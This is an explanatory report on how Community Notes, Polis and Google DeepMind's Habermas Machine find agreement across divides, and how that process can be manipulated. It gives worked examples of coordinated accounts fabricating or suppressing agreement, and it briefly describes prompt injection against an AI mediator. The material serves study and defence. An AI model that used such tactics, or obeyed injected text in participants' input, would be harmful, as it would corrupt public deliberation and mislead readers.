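# How manipulable are bridging-based ranking and AI consensus finding in public discourse?

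## What are these systems, and what counts as manipulating them?

Bridging-based ranking orders posts, comments or notes in a way that rewards approval from people who usually disagree with one another. Its best-known use is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter). Users write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users' ratings determine which notes everyone sees under the posts. AI consensus finding has a similar aim, but it uses a large language model that takes in the opinions of a divided group and drafts a statement that people on every side might endorse. Both systems use a calculation to present people's common ground to the public, so anyone who wants a particular result has a motive to tamper with the calculation or its inputs.

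### Engagement, majority and agreement across a divide

Most social media feeds rank by engagement. The platform predicts which items a user is likely to click, like, comment on or share, and puts those first. A platform could instead rank by majority, counting approvals regardless of who gives them. Bridging-based ranking considers who gives each approval.

An invented example shows how far the results can differ. An opponent of the city council posts, "The council closed 40 libraries last year." Two users propose notes. Note A reads, "False, like everything the opposition puts out about the budget." Note B reads, "The council's own list shows 4 closures. Another 36 branches cut their hours," and links to the list. Sixty supporters of the council and 40 opponents rate both notes.

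| | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies, likes and reposts | 240 | 70 |
| "Helpful" ratings from 60 supporters | 57 | 32 |
| "Helpful" ratings from 40 opponents | 3 | 24 |
| All "helpful" ratings | 60 | 56 |

Ranking by engagement picks Note A, because insults draw replies. Ranking by majority approval also picks Note A, by 60 to 56. Bridging-based ranking compares approval within each camp. Note A is approved by 95% of the supporters and under 8% of the opponents, while Note B is approved by a little over half of each camp. Bridging-based ranking therefore places Note B under the post, although fewer people approve of it overall.

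Real platforms have no list of supporters and opponents, so Community Notes infers from past ratings who tends to disagree with whom. It places raters and notes on one main axis of disagreement and credits a note only for the support that this axis does not explain.

Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and society, made the general case for such ranking in the Belfer Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking* in May 2022. He argued that platforms reward divisive behaviour with attention, which brings money and power, so the ranking rule helps determine which politicians and journalists succeed. The principle had already been used on a small scale in the run-up to Australia's 2013 election, when the discussion site YourView raised participants' credibility ratings if people who disagreed with them supported their comments.

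*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) gives the fullest definition of bridging. It defines a system as bridging to the extent that it increases "mutual understanding and trust across divides". Platforms cannot measure that directly, so designers use a stand-in that the paper calls diverse approval, which means that people who would normally disagree with an author approve of what the author wrote. Diverse approval does not require a majority, or even agreement on the substance, since a reader may respect an argument and still reject it. Ovadya and Thorburn thought less of another possible stand-in, showing people more content from the other side, because some research suggests that this can make relations worse.

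Diverse approval has known flaws as a stand-in for what these systems aim to promote. Puppy videos win it without improving political debate. People on the left and the right may also share a prejudice against a minority, and a text expressing that prejudice would bridge them. A high score therefore shows that a text is acceptable to both sides, but it is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that acceptability and accuracy go together. Ovadya and Thorburn judged that they appeared to do so in Community Notes.

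### Ranking and drafting

Ranking systems, such as Community Notes and Polis, choose among texts that people have submitted. Polis is open-source software for public consultations, which Taiwan has used for digital policy. Participants submit short comments and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's comments. The software places people who voted alike close together, sorts them into two to five groups, and gives the most prominence to comments that have support across the groups. Community Notes uses a continuous scale instead of separate groups. Its notes appear under posts seen by a mass audience, whereas Polis results inform whoever runs the consultation.

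Drafting systems write the text themselves. An AI mediator such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine collects written opinions from a small group and produces a statement for the group to judge. This changes where an attacker can intervene. A ranking system can promote a bad note only if someone has written it and enough apparent opponents have rated it well. A mediator's statement also depends on the language model and the operator's instructions, and participants may not have written any of its text.

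### From Birdwatch to Latin America

Twitter (now X) launched Community Notes in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and the system has run worldwide since 2022. YouTube began piloting a similar system in June 2024 and Meta formally launched one in April 2025, according to *The trust consensus paradox* from ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation. Meta adopted X's open-source algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and ended its paid outside fact-checking programme in the United States. TikTok introduced its version, Footnotes, a few months later and kept its fact-checkers.

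Meta's version remains fully active only in the United States. In September 2026 the company began tests in 16 Latin American countries, where people can sign up as contributors but no notes are visible yet. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the publication rule in the same terms as X's. People who have disagreed in past ratings must agree that a note is helpful, and a majority is not enough. The American programme has attracted more than 1.4 million contributors and published more than 50,000 notes in a year and a half. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares this with the 49.34 million pieces of content that carried a fact-checking label in the European Union in 2025. The gap reflects the difference in coverage but overstates the difference in checking work, because Meta's software copies a fact-checker's label onto duplicates,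 whereas a community note spreads to near-identical posts only if contributors agree that it fits them.

Publication is also rare on X. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, counted 1.85 million notes and 126.9 million ratings up to January 2025. Of those ratings, 59.7% were "helpful", yet only 7.9% of notes were published. Another 4.0% had the status "not helpful", and the remaining 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings.

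Published notes reduce the spread of a post. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts on X in spring 2023 and compared each post that received a published note with a weighted average of similar posts whose proposed notes stayed unpublished. After the note appeared, posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than the comparison predicted. Over a post's whole life the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%, because much of the spread happens before a note arrives. Delaying a note therefore helps someone who wants to protect a false post, even if the note is eventually published.

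### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to change what one of these systems publishes by corrupting its inputs or its rule. Corrupt inputs include insincere ratings and opinions, and text written to influence the software instead of readers. An operator corrupts the rule by secretly changing it to get a particular result.

In the library example, suppose one person controls fifty accounts and has them rate other notes for some weeks the way opponents of the council do. All fifty then mark Note A as helpful. The platform now counts 90 apparent opponents, of whom 53 approve, so Note A, a partisan insult, appears to have 59% approval from the other side. This is fabricated agreement, used here for promotion, which means getting a poor note published. Suppression keeps a good note from being published. If thirty accounts agree to mark Note B as unhelpful, its approval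 among apparent opponents drops from 60% to 34%, and it may never appear. In both cases the accounts are coordinated raters, because they rate by arrangement to change a note's status.

Suppose instead that most of the council's supporters, without coordinating, rate Note B down because it admits that 36 branches cut their hours, and the note fails. Some may honestly think the shorter hours are irrelevant, which is plain disagreement. Others rate out of loyalty, which is partisan rating. Mündges argues that the rule effectively gives partisans a veto and that accurate notes on viral falsehoods regularly fail because of it. Readers of the false post lose as much as they would under suppression, but the remedy is different. Removing fake or colluding accounts does nothing about thousands of sincere partisans. Lowering the bar for publication would let through some of the notes they block, but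 it would also make promotion easier.

A false note can also appear without bad intent. If the writer of Note B misread the list and both camps trusted the link without opening it, the note would be shown with real agreement behind it.

Some cases are borderline. A lone rater who privately finds a note helpful but marks it unhelpful is misreporting a preference, which voting theorists count as manipulation even without fake accounts or a conspiracy. Ratings alone cannot reveal this misreporting. Ovadya and Thorburn asked what "bridging-bait" would look like, meaning content made to score well on a bridging measure without serving its purpose. A writer who drops a sneer so that the other side will accept a correction is doing what the system exists to encourage, but one who learns which phrasings raters approve without checking, and uses them to spread a false claim, is exploiting it.

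Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, suppose that a fraction of raters submit strategic ratings on chosen notes, and measure how far each note's score moves from the score that honest raters alone would have produced. An algorithm is robust if the scores move little. The researchers point out that this cannot be the only test, since an algorithm that gave every note the same score would be perfectly robust and useless. The measure works in simulations, where the researchers insert the strategic ratings themselves, but on a live platform nobody knows what the honest-only score would be. A note may be unpublished because of suppression, partisanship or too few readers, and the 88.1% of notes still waiting for ratings include all three.

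### Raters, writers, participants and operators

Four kinds of actor can manipulate these systems, and each controls something different.

On X, raters choose which notes to rate, so a group can concentrate its ratings on a target. Meta requires contributors to have an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication, and it ignores their ratings until they have submitted ten. These requirements make fake accounts harder to set up, but they don't show whether an account's ratings are sincere. The Oversight Board, a panel that Meta set up to review its content decisions, observed in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* that the method assumes contributors are diverse and independent and rate in good faith.

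Writers decide which notes there are to rate. Since July 2025, they have included automated accounts, called AI note writers, that propose notes on X. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* found that eight such accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), X's own account of the programme, explains that human raters still decide which of these notes the public sees. However, raters cannot publish a correction that nobody has proposed, and their attention is limited.

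In a deliberation on Polis or with an AI mediator, the same participants state opinions and judge the result. They can exaggerate a view to pull the outcome towards it, or vote down a statement they would accept in the hope of getting a better one. With an AI mediator, they can also attempt prompt injection, which means including text in a contribution that is meant to make the language model follow it as an instruction.

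Operators set the rules and have the widest influence. They choose the threshold for publication, the model of who disagrees with whom, who may take part, and the order in which raters see notes. Meta writes that it "does not decide what gets rated or written", but it ranks the feed from which contributors pick notes, giving priority to recent notes on viral posts. Disclosed choices like these are ordinary design, and outsiders can argue about them. Operators can also write notes themselves. DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI note writers that dominate Community Notes. X therefore has a conflict of interest, because it sets the publication rule for its own notes. This would become manipulation if X secretly tilted the rule in their favour.

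### Open code, open ratings

Outsiders can check for such a tilt only if they can rerun the calculation. X publishes the Community Notes code and, after a 48-hour delay, the full record of ratings, and invites anyone to audit them. Anyone, including an attacker, can therefore reconstruct every rater's position and every note's score. In Asterisk's interview *The Making of Community Notes*, Jay Baxter of the Community Notes team said they chose not to simply add up votes partly because a plain count would be too easy to game when the data and algorithm are public.

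Selvam and colleagues later used only the public code and data, on a single machine, to show that a coordinated group could fabricate agreement in the core of the algorithm. X then changed its production system to counter the method. An attacker could have done the same analysis and kept it secret, but without the published data, independent researchers could not have measured the weakness.

Meta told the Oversight Board that it planned to release data comparable to X's, but Indicator's *Tracking the AI takeover of Community Notes* notes that Meta and TikTok copied Community Notes without the data transparency. In September 2026, the Board's co-chairs were still asking for performance data and researcher access before any further expansion, in the *Statement on Meta’s Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026). Secrecy may slow attackers, but it also hides successful attacks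 from everyone except the company. Nearly all the measurements of manipulation therefore come from X. Applying them to Meta assumes that the two systems behave alike, which is plausible because they share an algorithm but uncertain because Meta hasn't disclosed its safeguards.

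## How does Community Notes detect agreement across political lines?

Community Notes infers who tends to disagree with whom through matrix factorization, a statistical method that models each rating using a few numbers learned for the rater and the note. The method became famous through the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how each viewer would rate films, but Community Notes needs one number per note that holds for everybody. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) explain in *Birdwatch*, the Twitter team's original account of the algorithm, how they took that number from a different part of the same model.

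### The model and its terms

The software turns each rating into a number: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". It then fits one equation to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness score + (rater's position × note's position)

The overall mean reflects how readily raters call notes helpful. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports a value of 0.17 on X's data from June 2025. Generosity is one rater's tendency to be kinder or harsher than that overall level, and Selvam and colleagues put its average at 0.17 as well. Each note also has its own helpfulness score, which is below 0.24 for half of all notes. These three typical values add up to 0.58, close to the actual average rating of about 0.6.

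The last term accounts for raters favoring notes from their own side. Suppose a rater of average generosity has the position −0.5, and a note with a helpfulness score of 0.20 has the position −0.6. The product of the positions is +0.30, so the predicted rating is 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.84. For an equally generous rater at +0.5, the product is −0.30 and the predicted rating is 0.24. The difference comes from the raters' positions and doesn't change the note's helpfulness score, which remains 0.20.

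No one assigns meanings to the positions in advance. Goyal and colleagues note that flipping the sign of every position would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a negative or positive sign does not by itself mean left or right. In practice the axis usually follows political orientation, because that is what most often divides the raters.

The software finds these numbers by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of the overall mean, of each rater's generosity and of each note's score, but only 0.03 times the square of each position. The fit therefore uses raters' positions first wherever they can explain a pattern of ratings, and a note's score rises mainly on support that positions leave unexplained. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on scores because they would rather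 miss good notes than publish bad ones.

Community Notes uses a simple model that assigns two numbers to each note and each rater. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, counts about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, and X refits the whole model every hour.

A single axis captures human disagreement only crudely. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it reduced the error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add axes as the programme grew, but X still uses one. Selvam and colleagues explain that extra axes might pick up differences in writing style or taste in humour, so a note could earn credit for bridging people who differ only in those ways. Goyal and colleagues add that a typical rater has rated fewer than 1% of notes, which is too little data to place anyone reliably on several axes. They also cite the US Congress, where one dimension explains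 over 83% of the variation in roll-call votes. That is good evidence for using one axis in American politics, but weaker evidence for using one in a system that runs worldwide.

Wojcik and colleagues tested whether the inferred axis corresponds to real political differences by showing notes to Twitter users outside the programme, who could state their party. In a December 2021 survey of 7,387 people, Democrats found the notes chosen by matrix factorization about 3 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler rules, and Republicans about 10 points more. One of the simpler rules required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". People who saw the notes chosen by matrix factorization were also 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post. Twitter used this survey to pick the algorithm, and selecting that way tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's performance. In an April 2022 survey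 of 15,935 people, with newer notes, the reduction in agreement was about 26%.

### Fitting a line

Once each rater's generosity and position are fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line to its ratings. Each rating, minus the overall mean and the rater's generosity, is plotted against the rater's position. The line's slope is the note's position, and its height at position zero is the helpfulness score. The score therefore estimates how a rater who leans neither way would judge the note.

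Two invented notes show the effect. To simplify the arithmetic, the example ignores the penalties, the mean and generosity, and gives every rater a position of either −0.5 or +0.5.

| | "Helpful" at −0.5 | "Helpful" at +0.5 | Overall support | Slope | Height at zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-sided note | 10 of 10 | 0 of 2 | 83% | −1 | 0.50 |
| Bridging note | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 83% | 0 | 0.83 |

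With only two positions, the line passes through the average rating of each group. For the one-sided note, it falls from 1 on the left to 0 on the right and crosses the middle at 0.50. A thousand more supporters at −0.5 would not raise that midpoint, because the average there is already 1. For the bridging note, both averages are 0.83, so the line is flat, although a majority vote would give both notes the same result.

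Often the other side has not rated the note. Many lines then fit the points equally well, and the penalties determine which one the software picks. To be published, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and +0.5. Suppose many raters of average generosity share the same position and all call a note helpful. Subtracting the mean and the raters' generosity from each rating leaves 0.66 to account for. The published penalties imply the following limits as the number of such ratings grows.

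| Supporters' position | Note's score | Note's position | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.29 | −0.73 | Fails on score and position |
| −0.3 | 0.46 | −0.68 | Fails on position |
| −0.1 | 0.63 | −0.31 | Passes |

With equal penalties on scores and positions, the supporters at −0.5 alone would have raised the note's score to 0.53, and its position of −0.26 would also have been within the limit. Much of the bridging therefore comes from the fivefold difference between the penalties. The limit on position excludes some one-sided notes that still score 0.40 or higher.

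The last row shows that neither test stops a group just off the centre. X therefore also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero, and sometimes more, but the two sides may still not be far apart. Laprevotte estimates that for 7.3% of the notes X published between November 2025 and August 2026, all the ratings on one side came from people within 0.35 of zero.

Raters near the middle of the axis have unusual influence because a rating from someone at zero directly affects the line's height there, while a rating from the far end mostly tilts it. The penalties also keep raters with short histories close to zero, so newcomers look neutral until they have rated enough notes to show which side they lean toward. Goyal and colleagues call this both a strength and a vulnerability. It prevents a few chance ratings from placing a newcomer at one end of the axis, but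 it also counts people of unknown views as the neutral judges to whom the system gives the most influence.

### Why a good note also needs many ratings

The penalty on scores makes the bar depend on volume as well as on agreement. For each rating, subtract the overall mean, the rater's generosity and the product of the positions. Call the average remainder r, the support that the rest of the model leaves unexplained. If the note has k ratings, its score is

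score = r × k / (k + 8.97)

The effect is the same as adding about nine imaginary ratings with zero support to every note. Laprevotte calls them ghost ratings. Their number is the penalty of 0.15 multiplied by the average number of ratings per note, which is about 60. Rearranging the formula gives the condition for publication:

r ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k)

A note with r = 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach the threshold, one with r = 0.5 needs 36, and one with r = 0.45 needs 72. At r = 0.40 or below, no number of ratings is enough. If a note's position is zero and raters of average generosity support it unanimously, r is 0.66 and 14 ratings are enough. Approval from harsher raters raises r further, which helps to explain why Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum for publication at 10 ratings.

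This volume test arises because X multiplies 0.15 by the average number of ratings across all notes, so the ghost ratings have a large effect on a note with few ratings and almost none on a note with many. If X used each note's own number of ratings instead, the score would be r divided by 1.15 whether 10 people had rated the note or 10,000.

The test protects against publishing a note based on a few early ratings, which may be lucky or coordinated, but it also holds back many notes that raters like. Laprevotte found that, of 529,847 unpublished notes that met the main model's other conditions, a third (178,783) had an r of at least 0.40 but too few ratings. These notes would eventually have passed if later raters had resembled the earlier ones. But among those at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no rating from a qualified rater after the first day, and 68.8% received none after the third.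 The figures depend on his reconstruction of X's scorer, which reproduced about 78% of X's publications, and early raters may be unusually favourable. Even so, 178,783 is large compared with the 91,670 notes that X published from November 2025 to August 2026.

A note meets the condition when the remainders of its k ratings add up to at least 0.40 × (k + 8.97). Each new rating raises the required total by 0.40, so a "helpful" rating whose own remainder is below 0.40 can push the note under the threshold. This defect matters for the guarantees of voting theory.

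### From proposal to lock

A contributor, either a person or an AI note writer, proposes a note under a post. X is also piloting collaborative notes, which can produce several versions for one post. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) applies the core model to each version separately. A new note has the status "Needs More Ratings", and the general public does not see it.

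Contributors find notes while reading posts, through a feed called "Needs Your Help", or through notifications. They give one of the three ratings and can tick reasons, such as missing or unreliable sources. If many raters report such problems, X raises the note's required score from 0.40 to 0.50. Writers can withdraw their notes. X's own AI writer checks its notes every 60 seconds and deletes those that seem bound to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

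A note enters the main calculation once it has five ratings. In the 2022 version, the software ran the model twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time. It counted only ratings made before the note's status and other people's ratings became public, so that nobody could earn a good record by copying. This test and a similar one of the notes people had written removed about half of the raters and ratings before the second run. X still excludes raters who consistently disagree with the final outcomes. Community Notes therefore measures agreement among people whose past ratings have tended to match its results, which keeps out careless raters and may keep out some thoughtful dissenters.

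A note that passes the main model also needs a minimum surplus of "helpful" over "not helpful" ratings, and separate anti-abuse filters look for accounts that coordinate their ratings. On 10 November 2025, X put a second model into production, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025) attributes a new scoring pilot that X announced that month to criticism that notes appeared too slowly. With the second model, the 0.40 rule no longer applies to every published note. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, only 59.2% of the notes that X published met both the score and position requirements of the main model, though some of the shortfall probably comes from inaccuracies in the reconstruction.

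X also checks some notes against population-sampled ratings, which it requests from contributors it chooses. People who come across a note on their own are an unrepresentative sample. They have seen the post because they follow its author or someone who shared it, and Wojcik and colleagues observed that such users were much more likely to rate its notes. A coordinated group can also seek out a particular note to rate. When X chooses the raters, neither the author's following nor the group's plans determine who rates. X recalculates the note's score from the requested ratings alone and withholds publication if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings.

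Population-sampled ratings also give researchers an outside measure of quality. Laprevotte found that 90.8% of these ratings were "helpful" for notes that X published. When he simulated lowering the main model's threshold from 0.40 to 0.31, about 37,000 more notes qualified. These were somewhat worse on average, with 83.8% of their sampled ratings "helpful". However, many notes have too few sampled ratings to judge. In two groups of about 11,500 notes that he compared, only 5.5% of one group and 28.8% of the other had enough.

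Once a note meets every condition, X holds it in a preview state for 30 to 60 minutes to gather more ratings. If it still qualifies, X publishes it with the status "Currently Rated Helpful". A note whose score falls to about −0.05 or lower becomes "Currently Rated Not Helpful", which effectively takes at least five ratings. All other notes stay at "Needs More Ratings".

Once a note is published, more people see and rate it, and their ratings can cause it to be hidden again. To keep notes from repeatedly appearing and disappearing, X lets some published notes stay up until their score falls below 0.39. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes written between November 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 43,782 were published at some point, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later disappeared. X locks a note's status two weeks after it is written, so later ratings no longer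 change it.

### How few notes appear, and how late

Laprevotte found that about 9% of notes are published. Other figures differ mainly because they cover different periods or use different definitions. In the *Consensus Stability* data, 10.0% of notes appeared at least once and 7.0% stayed up. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of X's public data by the policy institute R Street, found that 8.9% of notes by human writers and 18.0% of notes by AI writers were published among those from September 2025 to March 2026. Meta's equivalent rate is about 6%.

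*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes that succeed had been falling broadly since May 2024, and suggests that repeated failure may drive writers away. AI note writers have since raised the number of published notes, and the daily count grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

A shortage of ratings explains only some of the failures. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than 10 ratings, so close to half had enough to be considered for one. Among human-written notes with either 10 ratings or a verdict, 10.4% were judged helpful and 9.0% not helpful, which leaves about four in five without a verdict despite adequate attention. Some of these need more ratings, as the formula predicts. R Street points to others that most raters liked but that X's software holds back because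 their support came overwhelmingly from one side. More ratings would help those notes only if they came from raters with different views.

Notes that succeed arrive late. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), the median published note took 6.2 hours from its creation to be rated helpful, and the mean was 21.7 hours. Measured from the post itself, the first helpful note took a median of 15.3 hours and a mean of 65.7. Laprevotte gives a lower average of 26 hours after the post. A minority of very late notes raises these averages considerably, so the medians are a better guide to the usual wait. Notes have historically appeared after roughly 80% of a post's engagement, according to research that Laprevotte cites.

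The wait has two parts, writing a note and rating it, and AI writers shorten only the first. For health misinformation, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone writes a note and another 7.2 hours before the ratings produce a verdict. When X's own AI writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the AI writer's note came first 60% of the time. R Street found a median of 6.0 hours from proposal to verdict for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

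## How does an AI mediator draft a common statement?

An AI mediator such as the Habermas Machine drafts the statements itself and predicts most of the votes on them. Polis does neither, so its calculation is easier to follow and is a useful place to start.

### Ranking statements in Polis

Moderators start a Polis consultation by writing the prompt and deciding whether new comments need their approval before others see them. They can also add the first comments. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software then processes the votes. It records "agree" as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0, fills in missing votes with each comment's average, and leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven comments. Principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which data vary most, turns the table of votes into a two-dimensional map. A clustering algorithm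 then divides the people on the map into groups, choosing the number of groups that separates them most cleanly.

For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a member would agree with a comment:

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

It then multiplies all the groups' estimates together. Polis's makers call the product group-informed consensus, or group-aware consensus in the 2021 paper. In this invented example, everyone in a group of 100 and a group of 50 votes on two statements.

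| | "Agree" in group of 100 | "Agree" in group of 50 | Total | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement X | 90 | 10 | 100 | 91/102 × 11/52 = 0.19 |
| Statement Y | 65 | 32 | 97 | 66/102 × 33/52 = 0.41 |

Statement Y ranks higher although X has more votes in total. Because the group estimates are multiplied, a low estimate in any group lowers the whole score. *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, notes that one small group united against a comment can keep its score low even if every other group supports it unanimously.

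The added 1 and 2 have the same effect as giving each group two imaginary votes, one of them an "agree". This favors untested texts more than the ghost ratings in Community Notes do, because those all carry zero support. A comment with five "agree" votes from one group and no votes from the other scores 6/7 × 1/2 = 0.43, slightly more than Statement Y. Polis reduces this problem by showing new comments more often, but a high score means little until every group has cast a reasonable number of votes.

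The score also depends on how the software draws the groups. If the same 150 people formed two mixed groups of 75, with each statement's supporters spread evenly between them, X would score 0.44 and Y 0.41, and the order would reverse. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups. Choosing a clustering method therefore partly means choosing which disagreements count.

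*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes all these systems as working from a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. In Polis and Community Notes, the entries come from people's own votes and ratings, while the Habermas Machine uses a language model to infer most of the entries.

### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Google DeepMind named its mediator after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The system follows a practice called caucus mediation, in which a mediator hears each party privately before making a proposal. Participants never address one another. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a round that takes about 15 minutes and covers a single question,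 such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each of about five participants has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model, the drafting model, receives all the opinions and generates 16 draft statements for the group.
3. A smaller prediction model receives one person's opinion and one draft at a time, and scores how far that person is likely to agree with the draft. Sorting the scores gives each person a predicted ranking of the 16 drafts.
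4. The software holds an election on the predicted rankings and keeps the winning draft. It goes through drafting, prediction and election several times to produce the candidates that people see.
5. The participants rank four candidates themselves, and a real election under the same rule picks the winner.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine then drafts revised statements from the opinions, the winner and the critiques, and the participants rank these too.
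7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Four candidates therefore represent 64 drafts, of which the participants never see 60.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The researchers fine-tuned the drafting model, which has 70 billion parameters, on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. They trained the prediction model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, on earlier participants' rankings. Each ranking is split into pairs of statements, and the model learns to give the preferred statement in each pair a higher score. If it gives two drafts the scores s and t, it estimates the chance that the person prefers the first as e^s / (e^s + e^t), so a lead of 1 point means a chance of about 73%. The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions.

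With this specialised training, the small prediction model outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that the researchers had only prompted. Gemini 1.5 is now several generations old, so the result may not hold for current models.

### The Schulze rule

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze rule, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others head to head wins, but sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose nine people rank statements A, B and C as follows.

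| People | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so the majorities form a cycle. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) describes a method that resolves this by comparing chains of wins, each of which is only as strong as its weakest win. C's strongest chain to A is its direct win, with a strength of 5. A's strongest chain to C runs through B, with wins of 7 and 6, so its strength is 6. A therefore finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, with a chain strength of 7 against 5, and wins the election.

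Tessler and colleagues chose a rule of this kind so that very similar drafts would not split the vote, which is a risk when all 16 drafts come from the same model. If people could vote only for their favourite, three near-copies sharing 60% of the votes equally would get 20% each and lose to a different draft with 40%. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that the rule's formal guarantee covers only drafts that every voter treats alike, so merely similar drafts can still affect the outcome. They also object that the rule favours majorities.

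### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most recruited through an online crowdsourcing platform. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six participants and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training in writing group statements and could earn a bonus, worth up to about half their base pay, when the group preferred their text. In each round, the group saw one statement from its mediator and one from the machine. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

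This advantage over trained amateurs is modest, and it applies only to first statements, because this experiment had no critiques. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length raised the ratings, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view. The experiment doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional, who could question people and follow up on their answers. The machine's clearest advantage was speed, as it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

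Critiques improved the statements. Across three other experiments with 1,692 participants, between 64% and 68% of final choices favoured the revised statement over the first winner. People may prefer a revision just because they have put work into it, so the researchers ran a control with 245 new participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements, and participants ranked those statements higher. Critiques also gave the minority's opinions more weight. By the researchers' measure of textual similarity, that weight rose from 29% in the first statements, equal to the minority's average share of the group, to 36% in the revised ones.

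Participants also rated how far they agreed with a position, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after the session. Group agreement was the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60 points. In the three main experiments, agreement rose by about eight points on average. In the first, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Group agreement did not change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so exposure to other views does not explain the shift. The AI may not be essential either, because opinions converged in a similar way on rounds that the human mediator won.

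These shifts may be small for each person, because moving from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" is enough to change sides. Participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30.1% of rounds and not moving in 60.3%. The final survey came directly after the session, so it can't show whether the changes lasted.

The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023, with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. They met for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. On five of the questions, opinion tended to move in the same direction across the separate groups. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population and from 39% to 51% for making asylum easier, while views on Brexit did not change.

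When groups shift in the same direction, the cause could be good arguments, but it could also be a slant in the model that mediated for all of them. The researchers tested for a slant by checking whether groups moved towards agreement more often when the machine's statements leaned that way. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). With only about 126 observations, the test could have missed a modest effect. It also measured only which side a statement leaned towards, so it could not detect a slant in the reasons the statement gave or left out.

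### Where someone's choice enters

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), members of the original team and others reviewed the design and its open problems. The table compares the main choices in the 2024 experiments with alternatives that they or other researchers have raised.

| Point of choice | 2024 experiments | Alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
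| Question | A language model wrote 10,000 questions from 175 examples, and researchers vetted them | Let the public help set the agenda |
| Training data | Ratings and rankings from a UK convenience sample | Recruit for a wider range of views and ways of writing |
| Drafts | 16 samples, with exact duplicates excluded | Make the drafts cover the range of opinions |
| Predicted rankings | Inferred from each person's opinion and critique | Show people the predictions and let them correct errors |
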